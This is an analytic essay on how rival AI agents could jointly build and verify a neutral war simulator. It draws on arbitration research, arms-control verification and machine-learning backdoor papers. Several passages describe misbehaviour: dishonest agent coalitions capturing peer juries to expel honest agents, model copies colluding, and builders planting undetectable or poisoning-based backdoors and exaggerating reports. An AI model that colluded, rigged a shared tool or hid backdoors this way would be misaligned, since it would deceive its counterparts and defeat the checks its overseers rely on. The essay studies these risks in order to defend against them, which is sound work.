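Letting the parties choose can also affect how arbitrators behave. Bloom and Cavanagh note that many arbitrators earn a good part of their income from this work, so they may split their decisions between the two sides to remain acceptable to both. A company that hoped to sell simulators to many pairs of rivals might shift its verdicts towards 50 for the same reason, which would hurt the stronger side.

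### When each side brings its own simulator

The sides could avoid choosing a single builder by each supplying a simulator and combining the results. The simplest way is to average them, but this rewards exaggeration. If honest simulators would both return 60 but A rigs its own to return 75, the average rises to 67.5. B's best response is to rig its own to return a lower number. Every point of exaggeration moves the average by half a point, so in the end A's simulator returns 100, B's returns 0, and the average is 50 whatever the true odds are.

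Final-offer arbitration makes exaggeration risky because the arbitrator must choose one side's proposal and cannot choose a figure in between. If A reports 75, B reports 60 and a neutral judge thinks the right figure is 61, the judge picks B's number and A gains nothing from its lie. About three-quarters of the New Jersey disputes that went to arbitration were decided by final-offer arbitration.

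The sides will still exaggerate if they are unsure what the judge thinks. Suppose the judge's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50 and 70, and B reports 50. If A reports 70, the judge picks A's number half the time, and A gets 60 on average. A would get only about 59.4 on average by reporting 65, because it would get less when it won, or by reporting 75, because it would win too rarely. B faces the same choice in reverse, so A reports 70 and B reports 50. If the best forecast is 60, the verdict is then 10 points off whichever side wins, while the judge's own estimate would have been off by only 5 points on average. Final-offer choice does prevent a judge who secretly favours A from giving it more than it asked for.

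Another option is to add a third simulator that neither side controls and use the median of the three verdicts. If A's program returns 75, B's returns 60 and the third returns 61, the verdict is 61, and it would still be 61 if A's program had returned 100. A loses nothing by exaggerating, and would gain if the third program returned a number above A's honest one. So A may as well report 100, and B may as well report 0. The median is then always the third program's verdict, so the sides still have to agree on a neutral builder.

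If both sides reported their own simulators' results honestly, taking the median would limit the effect of a rigged third simulator. With honest reports of 62 and 59, a rigged result of 85 would produce a median of 62. But using the median removes any reason to report honestly. B can still run its own simulator in private. If it returned 60 and the neutral one returned 85, B would have good reason to ask where the two calculations diverged before giving up any territory.

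### Experts who favour whoever hired them

A side's own builder may be biased even if it is trying to be fair. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same sex offenders from their case files. They led some of the experts to believe that the prosecution had hired them, and others that the defence had. The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, by up to about 0.85 standard deviations, which is a large effect for a psychology experiment.

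According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, producing this result took only about 15 minutes of encouragement for each expert from a lawyer who claimed to represent one side or the other. The prosecution's experts then scored offenders about three points higher on average than the defence's on a widely used checklist of psychopathic traits. In 29% of all possible pairs of opposing experts, the prosecution's expert gave a score more than six points higher than the defence's. Ordinary variation would produce such a gap less than 3% of the time. The researchers later sent the participants their scores for comparison. The participants generally thought that other kinds of expert were the ones vulnerable to bias. Those in the public sector pointed to private practitioners, and the older experts pointed to the younger ones.

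The experts did not choose their side and no lawyer chose them, so these results cannot be explained by lawyers looking for experts who already lean their way. Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, found a similar effect among professional arbitrators. They gave arbitrators a short description of an imaginary case and asked how the parties should share the costs. Some were told which party had appointed them and others were not. As a group, the arbitrators tended to favour the party that had appointed them. *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, a Wolters Kluwer blog post about the experiment, distinguishes this effect from that of parties selecting sympathetic arbitrators. Hiding the appointer's identity should reduce the bias towards the appointing party, but a party can still nominate someone who already agrees with it.

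The bias may depend on how much room the task leaves for judgement, and building a war simulator leaves a great deal. Otzipka and Volbert (2026) point out in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* that the effect in the Murrie experiment was weaker on a more standardised test of reoffending risk.

Otzipka and Volbert asked 159 people trained in assessing witnesses to judge an allegation of child abuse on behalf of the defence, the prosecution or the court. The final ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the allegation. Half of the participants used a grid to compare every piece of evidence with every possible explanation, but this made no significant difference. More than half of all participants were still students, so experienced experts might behave differently. Still,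 requiring the simulator's builders to document their reasoning would probably not be enough to remove this kind of bias.

These experiments support procedures such as striking and shortlisting, in which the winning builder does not owe the job to one side in particular. The sides could also split the fee equally and not tell the builder which of them nominated it. A three-member panel with one appointee from each side is more open to bias, because those two members may favour the side that appointed them. Their biases cancel out if they are equally strong, but they may not be.

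### Panels of AI judges

Rival agents might ask a panel of AI judges to choose the builder, or to decide between competing simulators. *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, a Google DeepMind paper posted on 4 December 2026, tested how well juries of AI agents resist a takeover. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026), the researchers ran more than 200 simulations of a community of 100 agents working on 71 mathematical conjectures. Most of the agents ran on versions of Google's Gemini 4. When the agents had no way to police one another, 44% to 50% of the proofs in their shared library were fraudulent. With governance mechanisms in place, they retracted every fraudulent proof and expelled every offender without punishing any honest agent.

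This changed when the dishonest agents worked together and made up about half of the community. They took over the peer juries and used them to remove honest agents. Independent juries and juries of designated "police" agents resisted them better.

Majority voting is dangerous when about half the potential jurors are dishonest. Suppose jurors are drawn at random from a large pool. If 20% of the pool is dishonest, a jury of five has a dishonest majority about 6% of the time, and a jury of eleven about 1% of the time. If 30% is dishonest, the figures are 16% and 8%. At 50%, the chance is one in two however large the jury is. A panel would start at that level if two rivals each filled half of it with their own agents. Most of the judges would therefore have to come from elsewhere, and an outsider may have its own interest in who wins.

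The calculation also assumes that the jurors act independently, which copies of one model may not do. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which many copies of a model take the same quiz. Each copy has notes with only some of the answers, so the copies can gain by colluding. Groups that mixed two models colluded less than the results for each model alone would suggest, because the copies of each model formed their own community. A panel drawn from several developers' models should therefore be harder to capture than an equally large panel of copies of one model.

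DeepMind's juries also had an easier task than judges of a war simulator would. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check whether a proof is valid, so there was a reliable way to establish who had cheated. Judges would have no such check for a forecast of a war that never takes place.

### The consultants on the Nile dam

In the dispute over the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam, rival governments jointly chose outside experts to make a forecast. Ethiopia was building the dam on the Blue Nile, upstream of Sudan and Egypt. Egypt, which gets more than 90% of its water from the Nile, feared that filling the reservoir would leave it short. The three governments needed to know how much harm the dam would do, and each had a stake in the answer.

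A panel of ten experts had already reported on the dam in 2013. According to ENR, a construction trade magazine, there were no known studies of the dam's effect on the river's flow, so the panel relied on documents from the Ethiopian government and at least four visits to the site. The panel called Ethiopia's hydrological study "very basic" and warned that if Ethiopia filled the reservoir in dry years, the water at Egypt's High Aswan Dam would fall to its minimum operating level for at least four years in a row.

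In September 2014 a committee of the three countries decided to commission further studies, and in April 2015 it selected the French consultancy BRL and the Dutch research institute Deltares. BRL's share of the work was 70% and Deltares's was 30%, according to *Citing Lack of Independence, Experts Pull Out of Ethiopia's GERD*, a page by the river-protection group International Rivers.

Deltares withdrew that September, after three months of negotiations with BRL over how they would work together. It said the conditions set by the committee and BRL did not guarantee that "an independent high-quality study could be carried out", but did not disclose them. The withdrawal caused an outcry in Egypt, where people feared further delay. Al-Monitor reported at the time that the study should have been finished in March, that the research had not begun, and that Ethiopia had completed 47% of the dam.

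The committee chose another French firm, Artelia, to replace Deltares on 29 December 2015, after a three-day meeting of water and foreign ministers in Khartoum. Egypt said it was satisfied, and Ethiopia's foreign minister called the choice a sign of progress. When clients can set conditions after choosing an expert, the experts who care most about their independence are the most likely to leave. This does not mean that Artelia or BRL slanted the work. Rivals choosing a simulator's builder could reduce the risk of losing independent experts by fixing the terms of the job before they pick anyone.

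The talks broke down in November 2017. ENR's *Tripartite Talks on Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam Collapse* reports that the three water ministers, meeting in Cairo, failed to agree on what to do with the findings and recommendations of BRL and Artelia. Egypt had accepted the consultants' initial report, but Ethiopia and Sudan wanted changes, including to the baseline, the level of water use against which the study would measure the dam's effects.

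The choice of baseline could largely determine the result. Egypt claims 55.5 billion cubic metres of Nile water a year, based on a 1929 agreement with Britain and a 1959 agreement with Sudan. If the study used that share as its baseline, any reduction below it would count as harm done by the dam. Ethiopia was not a party to either agreement, and accepting the figure even as a technical assumption might have strengthened Egypt's legal claim. The governments had agreed on who would do the study but not on what it should measure. Two AI agents could have the same problem if they chose a builder before agreeing on what counts as winning the war or which forces each side would start with.

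Ethiopia kept building its dam during the talks. By the Cairo meeting the dam was more than 60% complete, and Ethiopia's water minister told Al Jazeera that construction "will never stop". A side that grows stronger with time has reason to delay choosing who builds the simulator, or to dispute the terms after the choice is made. Arbitration systems deal with part of this problem by appointing an arbitrator even if one party won't cooperate. Two agents could likewise agree to pick the builder by random draw if they haven't chosen one by a set date. But the draw would settle only who the builder is, and the agents could still disagree about the work itself. The Nile talks survived the replacement of one firm but later failed over the content of the study.

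## A simulator written jointly by the rivals

Rivals who cannot agree on an outside builder could write the simulator together, with each side watching the other's work. With this method, joint construction, they do not have to choose an expert, but they must agree on what goes into the program, and the Nile talks failed at that step. For AI agents, the evidence is theoretical and comes from forum arguments, a toy game and a small computer experiment. Practical evidence comes from a radiation detector that Britain and Norway designed together and from a shared model of the Nile.

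### Building one machine while both sides watch

The idea first came up as a solution to a different problem, how one AI could prove to another what program it runs. If A shows B some code, B can't tell whether A really runs it. In a forum proposal that a later participant credited to Tim Freeman, A and B build a new machine together and both check that it runs the published program. A then gives the new machine everything it owns and shuts down.

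The later participant extended this to both sides. The two AIs exchange proposals until they agree on a program. They build a machine to run it, each monitoring the construction, then hand over all their resources to the machine and shut down. Another participant asked for a version simple enough to program and got a toy game in reply.

In the game, a construction service takes a program from each player and builds one machine for each different program, so two identical programs produce one shared machine. Each player then chooses whether to give its resources to the machine built from its program. If it does, the machine makes the player's moves from then on. The machines, and any players who kept their resources, then play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other side gets nothing.

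If both players submit a program that cooperates only when everyone has joined, and both hand over their resources, each gets 3. A player that submits a different program or holds back its resources faces a machine that defects, and gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

The game's weakness is that it assumes the players already have the trustworthy service they need. In the game, the service never swaps a program or secretly works for one client, but nothing explains how two enemies would obtain such a service. The participant who proposed the merger admitted taking the technology for granted. The merger was also meant only to enforce agreements. Participants worked out that any outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself alone, so the players still have to bargain over which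 program to submit.

### What changes when the machine only makes a forecast

Building a simulator together is much less risky than merging. Neither side shuts down or gives up its weapons, so neither risks handing over its resources before the other does. If B comes to distrust the simulator, it can refuse the verdict and fight, whereas after a merger B would no longer exist to object.

Each side can also build its own copy. If both copies run the same code on the same descriptions with the same random seed, they should return the same verdict, and any difference would show that something was wrong with at least one. But A might not want to put a full description of its forces into a machine that B controls. Matching verdicts also wouldn't reveal a flaw that A had slipped into the shared design, because both copies would have it.

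The disadvantage of a simulator is that it does not enforce the agreement. A merged machine would carry out the agreement itself, but rivals who build a simulator keep their forces and can ignore the result. To make the agreement hold, they have to rely on a deposit, or on a split that leaves each side better off than war.

They also still have to agree on the model. In the five-battle war described earlier, A would want its chance of winning each battle set at 0.60 and B would want 0.55, which changes the verdict by nine percentage points. Each side can work out which value suits it, so setting each parameter becomes a small negotiation over the stakes.

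### Combining two private models

In *Collaborative game specification*, Clifton (2021) proposes a way for two agents with different models of a dispute to agree on a common one. Each agent starts with a private model, which its designers may have to extract from its behaviour. The agents report their models to each other, possibly distorting them. If the reports differ too much, each agent acts on its own model. Otherwise, they average the reports and follow the solution to the combined model.

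Clifton illustrates this with a version of Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to yield and the worst outcome is that neither does. The better outcome for the pair depends on a payoff that each agent observes with a random error. Agents acting alone each pick the outcome that looks best for the pair and play their own part in it. Because of the errors, they pick different outcomes half the time, and in a quarter of all games neither yields. When they accept each other's reports, they act on the same averaged payoffs, so they pick the same outcome and never both refuse to yield.

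Clifton ran 1,000 simulated games with the size of the errors, sigma, set at 0.5. Each designer could have its agent exaggerate by zero, one-third, two-thirds or one sigma. The agents rejected reports that differed by 8 sigma or more, a cutoff that Clifton chose by trial and error. For exactly one pair of exaggerations, neither designer would gain by changing its own.

This cutoff is very loose. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of sigma, two agents that exaggerate as much as they can will reject each other's reports about once in 90,000 games. The experiment therefore illustrates the benefit of sharing a model better than how refusal discourages lying.

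The role of refusal is easier to see with a verdict. Suppose the best honest forecast gives A 60 points and each side would lose 10 points in a war. Each side's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The sides report their estimates and must accept the average, unless the reports differ by more than a set cutoff, in which case they fight. Without a cutoff, A would report 100 and B would report 0. The cutoff limits how much each side exaggerates, because exaggerating gets it a better verdict but makes war more likely. The table shows the results.

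| Largest difference the sides accept | Chance of war if both are honest | Points by which each side exaggerates | Chance of war with that exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 48% | 1.5 | 52% |
| 10 points | 16% | 2.5 | 25% |
| 20 points | 0.5% | 7 | 20% |

The two exaggerations cancel out, so the verdict is still 60 on average, but they cause extra wars. Raising the cutoff above 20 does not help, because the sides then exaggerate more and still fight about a fifth of the time. This is why Clifton concludes that agents who can't check each other's models must sometimes fail to agree. If they never refused, nothing would limit how much they exaggerate. The refusals also have to be binding, because once both sides have reported, they would usually rather accept a slightly inflated verdict than go to war.

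Clifton notes that agents would do better if they could verify parts of each other's models. Writing the simulator jointly might allow this, since A would have to defend each parameter with evidence that B could examine, instead of reporting a single number.

#### Differing starting assumptions

The table assumes that both sides' estimates scatter around the same number. The estimates may centre on different numbers if the agents began with different assumptions about how wars work, perhaps because their developers trained them on different examples. Suppose A's honest estimates centre on 66 and B's on 54. With a cutoff of 10 points, the talks would fail about 61% of the time even if neither side lied, and B could not tell A's honest optimism from exaggeration.

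Clifton calls this the prior selection problem and acknowledges that collaborative game specification also has it. In the formal version of the scheme, both developers train their agents on the same distribution of situations, and the agents later face situations from that distribution. Clifton describes this as extremely unrealistic. Rival developers would have to coordinate their training before their agents could use the method to reconcile what they had learned.

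A shared model can also be wrong. Clifton gives the example of agents who underestimate the chance of a false alarm about a nuclear launch, and so put their weapons on sensitive triggers, believing nobody will ever fire them. If two rivals make the same mistake about a new weapon, averaging their models will preserve it, and neither will have a reason to object.

### Sabotage and how much checking is enough

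Even if A and B agree on a model, B has to make sure that A builds what they agreed. B can read every line A writes if the simulator is an ordinary program, but if it is a trained neural network, B can see the data A contributes without knowing what effect it will have. Researchers found in 2025 that a small amount of contributed training data can implant hidden behaviour in a model. A might supply thousands of genuine battle records, plus a few that teach the simulator to underrate any force with a feature that only B's forces have. Inspecting the finished network might not reveal this.

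The sides could train the simulator only on data that neither of them supplied. But A knows more about its own forces than any public record contains, and the simulator would be less accurate without that knowledge. The sides might do better to leave private facts out of the training data and enter them later in each side's description, where a person or program could read them.

In a speculative forum post from 2026, the author is fairly optimistic about such problems and expects powerful AI systems to negotiate lasting settlements between rival states. The author accepts that one side could subtly sabotage a jointly trained successor, and that every method of checking it would need checking too, but argues that a deal does not need perfect verification. The AIs could inspect each other and keep the new model in joint custody, large-scale concealment is hard, and people have made treaties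 work with much cruder tools. One reader objected that as the stakes rise, the fear of losing may become unbearable and lead to war before any settlement, so the author needs to show that AI will improve coordination faster than it raises this danger.

The acceptance rule gives some idea of how much verification is enough. In the earlier example, B could tolerate a suspicion of up to 25% if war would do it 10 points of damage. At 15 points of damage, the limit rises to 75%, which supports the author's case. But B would then concede up to 59 without any simulator, and A would settle for 56. Rivals can tolerate weaker checks when war would be more destructive, but they also have less need of a simulator to avoid such a war.

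### The British and Norwegian warhead detector

Nuclear disarmament raises a similar design problem. Inspectors want to know whether a sealed container holds material from a warhead, but the country that owns it can't show them the detailed measurements without revealing secrets. In 2007 Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began developing a device that would take the measurements, hide them and report only yes or no. The owner must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspectors must be sure that its answer is correct. A simulator that takes secret descriptions of two armies and returns one number would have to meet the same two demands.

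Norway and the United Kingdom agreed on a single design and each built a prototype, according to their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010). A detector records gamma radiation, and software checks whether it matches the declared material. The device then shows a green or red light and deletes the data. It is modular and built from standard commercial parts. Before a measurement, the inspectors can ask the host to replace any module and can then examine the one removed. Still, *NWS and NNWS* (2011), a talk by Høibråten, a scientist at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, describes the device as "only as good as the level of trust placed in it".

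The two countries first field-tested both prototypes in June 2009, when they acted out dismantling a bomb under an invented treaty. Norway played the nuclear power, Britain played the inspectors, and radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. According to *Research into Nuclear Disarmament* (2012), a report by NORSAR, one of the Norwegian institutes involved, the inspectors relied on the device four times and it confirmed the material each time. They ended highly confident that the declared objects had gone through the whole process.

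That confidence had limits, because the players only pretended to check that the equipment was genuine and unaltered, and none of the measurements could prove that the object had been a bomb to begin with. Similarly, a simulator can't prove that a side has described its forces truthfully.

In December 2010 the two countries swapped roles for a more confrontational exercise at a British nuclear weapons site. The planners told the British hosts to put security first and not to volunteer help. The hosts withheld the building plans and the container's design, and insisted on supplying and operating all the equipment. The inspectors discussed how they might use the radiation detector there, but knew too little about the building to rule out a trick by the host. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2012), a presentation to a meeting on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, reports that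 the inspectors completed their visit with little confidence in its results. Even with a jointly designed detector, they still needed to know how and where the host would use it.

The engineers then measured real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved the analysis, and tested it on standard samples in 2014. To find out which would be easier to authenticate, they wrote one version of the software in Ada, a high-level language, and another in assembly code, which is much closer to the instructions the processor runs. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by Norway and the United Kingdom, describes the device as a research tool and warns of several obstacles to using it in real inspections. The two governments concluded that joint design can help create confidence if the parties first write a thorough specification of the data, analysis, hardware and software.

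They also distinguish trust in the other side from confidence in one's own ability to catch it cheating. Two countries may trust each other very little and still be confident that they would notice a violation. Rival AI agents would need that confidence. The British and Norwegian work does not show whether enemies could gain it, because the two countries are allies and did not use the device to settle a real dispute.

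### Random choice among identical copies

When a host and inspectors share a device, each side wants to be the last to inspect it in private. If the host goes last, it could tamper with the device, and if the inspectors go last, they could add something that records secrets. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) proposes a way around this. The two sides design the device together, and the host checks several identical copies. The inspectors then pick one copy at random for the measurement and at least one more to take home and examine. The rest are locked away under a joint seal, and the two sides test the chosen device together before using it.

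The host does not know which copy the inspectors will pick, so it risks being caught if it tampers with any. Suppose there are ten copies, the inspectors examine one, and they always recognise tampering when they see it. The host has the best chance of getting a rigged copy into use undetected if it tampers with five copies. It then succeeds 28% of the time and is caught 50% of the time. If the inspectors examine four copies, the host does best by tampering with two, and it then succeeds 11% of the time and is caught 67% of the time.

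These odds hold only if nobody alters the devices after the choice. In *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues say this is especially hard to guarantee for a large machine deep inside the host's territory. In their view, random choice doesn't solve the authentication problem, but it moves the work to a laboratory where the inspectors have time and can take the device apart. They recommend building the device from small modules, which are cheaper to duplicate and easier to carry home.

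The British and Norwegian teams tried random choice in the 2010 exercise, but only for the container seals. The hosts supplied a batch, and the inspectors chose some at random to take away for testing. The UK-Norway Initiative judged that this partly made up for the hosts' control of the equipment.

Random choice would be most useful for the computers that run the simulator. Copies of a program are almost free to make, and both sides can compare them bit by bit. A hidden alteration to a processor is much harder to detect without taking the processor apart. But random choice doesn't help B if A has hidden a backdoor in the agreed design, because every copy contains it.

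### A shared model of the Nile

The Eastern Nile RiverWare model simulates the river and its dams, including the Ethiopian dam at the centre of the failed consultants' study. *Should Egypt Be Afraid of the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam?* (Wheeler, Whittington and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's construction as a collaboration across four countries, with about 30 visits and seven in-person training sessions. Participants included engineers from water ministries, dam operators, academics and consultants. This is looser than joint construction, in which each rival would watch every step and could veto any part of the design.

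The researchers used the model to study how much Ethiopia could harm Egypt if it wanted to, though they made clear that they were not accusing it of planning to. They compared three ways of running the dam. Ethiopia could maximise its own electricity, release extra water to help its neighbours in long droughts, or deliberately refill its reservoir when Egypt's was low. They ran the model on the drought of the 1980s and on 100 artificial sequences of river flow.

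Egypt had less than a 7% chance of any shortage, even if Ethiopia was hostile. In rare dry conditions, Egypt's annual shortage was 5.77 billion cubic metres under the hostile policy and 3.05 billion under the cooperative one. In the most extreme cases, Ethiopia could briefly withhold about 8 billion cubic metres, but in a repeat of the 1980s drought it would lose electricity worth about $1.4 billion by doing so. Refilling the reservoir could do Egypt serious harm only if Ethiopia had first lowered it to help Egypt.

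These results could reassure Egypt, but Wheeler and colleagues report no agreement based on them, and the reservoir is already full. By their account, Egypt still sees the dam as a threat to its existence, and Ethiopia still wants to run it solely for its own purposes.

The model assumes that Egypt tries to release 55.5 billion cubic metres a year from its High Aswan Dam, the same figure as in the baseline dispute that contributed to the official study's failure. The researchers could use it as a working assumption because no government had promised to abide by the result. If the three governments had agreed to divide the water according to the model's output, Ethiopia would have had good reason to contest the figure.

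## Open code and open weights

If A builds a simulator and publishes it, B can inspect it without having helped to write it. B sees only the finished work, but can examine it in private, for as long as B likes, with tools that A knows nothing about. How much B can learn depends on whether the simulator is an ordinary program or a trained model. The evidence comes from mathematical proofs, software engineering, a programming contest, two companies that opened their code to governments, and tests of current AI models, but none of it involves a forecast of war.

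### What a rival can read

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions for a processor. With the source code for the simulation of the five-battle war described earlier, B could find the line that sets A's chance of winning a battle at 0.55 and dispute the number. If B had only the compiled program, it would have to find that number in a long string of processor instructions.

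If the simulator is a trained model, its behavior depends mostly on its weights, the numbers that training produces. With open weights, B can run the model on any description and watch the internal calculations, but B can't find a line of code that sets an assumption about war. In this respect, weights are more like a compiled program than source code. The closest thing to their source is the training data, training code and random numbers used in training, and a builder can publish the weights without publishing any of them.

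### Clean source, corrupt program

Even if B reads every line of the source and finds nothing wrong, the compiled program may do something else. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains how. The C compiler is itself written in C, so an older version has to compile each new one. Thompson altered the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password that he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he made a second change, which put both changes back whenever the altered compiler compiled a new compiler. He could then delete both from the source. The source of the login program and the compiler was then clean, but any compiler that the altered one built from it still contained both changes.

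*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (David A. Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs, which never noticed. If B compiled a simulator with a compiler that A had corrupted in this way, the compiler could replace 0.55 with 0.60. That would raise the verdict from 59 to 68, and B would find nothing in the source to explain the change.

### Reproducible builds and double-compiling

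As a simple precaution, both sides can compile the source themselves and compare the results. This works if the build is reproducible, which according to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* means that anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical file. If A has slipped something into its compiled copy, B's copy will be different.

Ordinary software often fails this test for innocent reasons, such as a compiler that writes the time into the file. Volunteers have spent more than a decade removing such differences from Debian, a free operating system with many thousands of packages. In May 2026, 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PCs in its next release passed an independent rebuild, according to *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026). That month, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that the project had begun blocking new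 packages that nobody could reproduce. A simulator is a single program that its builder can design to be reproducible from the start, so B could reasonably insist on an exact match.

But if both sides use the same corrupt compiler, they will get the same corrupt program and their files will match. Diverse double-compiling deals with this by using a second, unrelated compiler to check the first. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, gives a formal proof that it works under stated assumptions. Suppose A supplies a compiler along with its source code, and B has a compiler of its own. In the simplest case, B would do the following:

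1. Compile the source of A's compiler with A's compiler. The result should be identical to A's compiler. A corrupt compiler can pass this test, but it confirms that B has the right source and settings.
2. Compile the same source with B's own compiler. The new compiler will differ from A's bit for bit, because B's compiler translates code in its own way, but it will behave as the source says.
3. Use this new compiler to compile the source again.
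4. Compare the result with A's compiler, bit for bit.

If A's compiler has no hidden additions, it behaves just like the one B made in step 2, so both turn the same source into the same file. The files differ if A's compiler has a hidden addition, because B's version lacks it.

The method assumes that B's compiler does not contain the same hidden addition, and that A's compiler always produces the same output from the same input. B's compiler can be slow and have unrelated faults. Wheeler suggests that it could even be secret, which would make it very hard for an attacker to prepare for. Rivals can each run the test with a compiler that the other has never seen, so neither has to trust the other's result.

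Wheeler tested the method on GCC, a large and widely used compiler, with an Intel compiler as the second compiler. The files did not match at first because GCC's build process had copied one library from an earlier stage instead of rebuilding it. This was harmless, but it took a long time to find. Once Wheeler corrected it, the files were identical. Two rivals could easily mistake such a mismatch for sabotage, so they would need to allow time to trace its cause.

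A match shows that the program behaves as its source code specifies. The source code could still have been written to deceive, and the operator might run a different program.

### Short code that hides a flaw

The 2015 Underhanded C Contest tested whether someone could hide a dishonest result in source code that reviewers are free to read. *The 2015 Challenge* (Underhanded C Contest, 2015) describes two imaginary countries that have signed a disarmament treaty, with inspectors checking each warhead for material such as plutonium. The task resembled that of the British and Norwegian detector. Entrants had to write a short program that compared a warhead's radiation with a reference and reported whether they matched. The program had to look innocent but accept a fake under conditions that a cheating country could arrange.

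*Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) reports more than 40 entries. Linus Åkesson of Sweden won with a program that Craver, who runs the contest, called "completely innocent, simple, short and readable". The judges also gave credit for plausible deniability, meaning that a reviewer who found the flaw could not easily tell it from a mistake. The contest's sponsor, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, noted in *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* that no standards existed for writing or reviewing arms-control software.

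The contest suggests that the delegates who distrusted the NSA's ciphers had some reason to stay wary despite the simple design. It did not measure how often reviewers miss hidden flaws, since the judges knew that every entry contained one. A war simulator would be much longer than Åkesson's program, and A could choose a flaw that takes effect only when a description mentions something only B's forces have.

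### Huawei and Kaspersky

Two companies let governments examine their source code and were still excluded from important markets. In 2010 the Chinese telecoms company Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, England, where security-cleared staff examined its products for the British authorities. In 2019 the centre's oversight board said it could give only limited assurance about the risks to national security. Staff had found serious defects in Huawei's software and could not be confident that the software running in British networks had been built from the source code they examined. British officials blamed poor engineering rather than the Chinese state.

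In July 2020 the government ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was new American sanctions, which would force Huawei to change its chip supply. Officials doubted they could keep vouching for the equipment after the change.

Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, opened a centre in Zurich in 2018 where governments and customers could review its source code. The United States had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products in 2017, and in 2024 it banned sales of the software to American customers. The US Commerce Department's main concerns were the Russian government's power over the company and the software's deep access to customers' computers, neither of which a source review could change.

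Open code would probably be more useful for a simulator than these cases suggest. Huawei and Kaspersky supply products that change constantly, so a clean review gives little assurance about next month's update. Two rivals need the simulator only once, and can freeze the version they have both inspected. Britain and the United States could also buy from other suppliers, so refusing did them much less harm than a war would. But Huawei's difficulty in matching source code to running software would matter just as much for a simulator. Reproducible builds address this problem.

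### Backdoors that testing cannot find

When the simulator is a trained model, B cannot rely on reading the source. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest builder can sometimes hide a backdoor that no feasible amount of checking will reveal. The proofs concern classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into classes, such as loans to approve or refuse. Someone with the backdoor's secret key can change any input very slightly to get whichever answer they want. With a similar backdoor in a simulator, A might turn a likely defeat into a likely victory by changing the last digit of one figure in its description.

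The proofs give different results depending on how much the inspector can see. If B can only give the model inputs and read its answers, a dishonest builder can hide a backdoor in any classifier. B could not find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. This result assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which much of internet security also relies on.

If B also has the weights and the training data, the proofs cover only two fairly simple kinds of model: those trained with random Fourier features, and networks with a single hidden layer. For these, no efficient procedure can tell a backdoored model from a clean one. The first case assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The second assumes that it's hard to find a group of fully interconnected points hidden in a large random graph. The paper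 leaves open whether undetectable backdoors are possible with other popular training methods.

So if B can only test the model, it can never rule out a backdoor, but full inspection might rule one out for some kinds of model. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest that a client could demand proof that the builder ran an agreed training procedure with random numbers the builder did not choose. This works if the builder only supplies computing power, but is much harder if the client hired the builder for its expertise, because the builder then designs the procedure.

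*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that one common kind of backdoor cannot be hidden this well. If an attacker can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, the model has to learn from those examples which inputs should trigger the backdoor. An inspector with the weights and as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule about equally well. Making the rule too complicated for the inspector to learn would also make it too complicated for the model. In experiments on four language models, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from the inspector.

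B would have difficulty getting the examples. In practice, defenders collect them from attempts to make a model misbehave or from incidents after release. Two rivals may use their simulator only once, so B might see its first example in the verdict itself and not recognise it. The result also does not cover attackers who write to the weights directly or choose the random numbers used in training.

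### Removing a backdoor without finding it

B might be able to make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

One of their examples is a program that adds numbers within a fixed range, wrapping round like a clock, but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks it to add those two results, which cancels out *u*. Each request looks random, so an error planted at a particular *x* and *y* rarely affects the result. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, and if the user repeats the process 101 times with new random numbers, the most common answer is right about 99% of the time.

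The method works only if the correct answers have a simple structure that lets the user break a question into random pieces. The paper proves that it works when the correct answers are close to a linear formula, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree, but the odds of a war may not follow any of these. The method also requires the model to be accurate for most inputs, which nobody can confirm for a war simulator. The method could remove a special response to A's secret signal, but if the simulator gives A eight points too many in every war, the answers to the random pieces will be biased the same way.

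### How often auditors find a hidden loyalty

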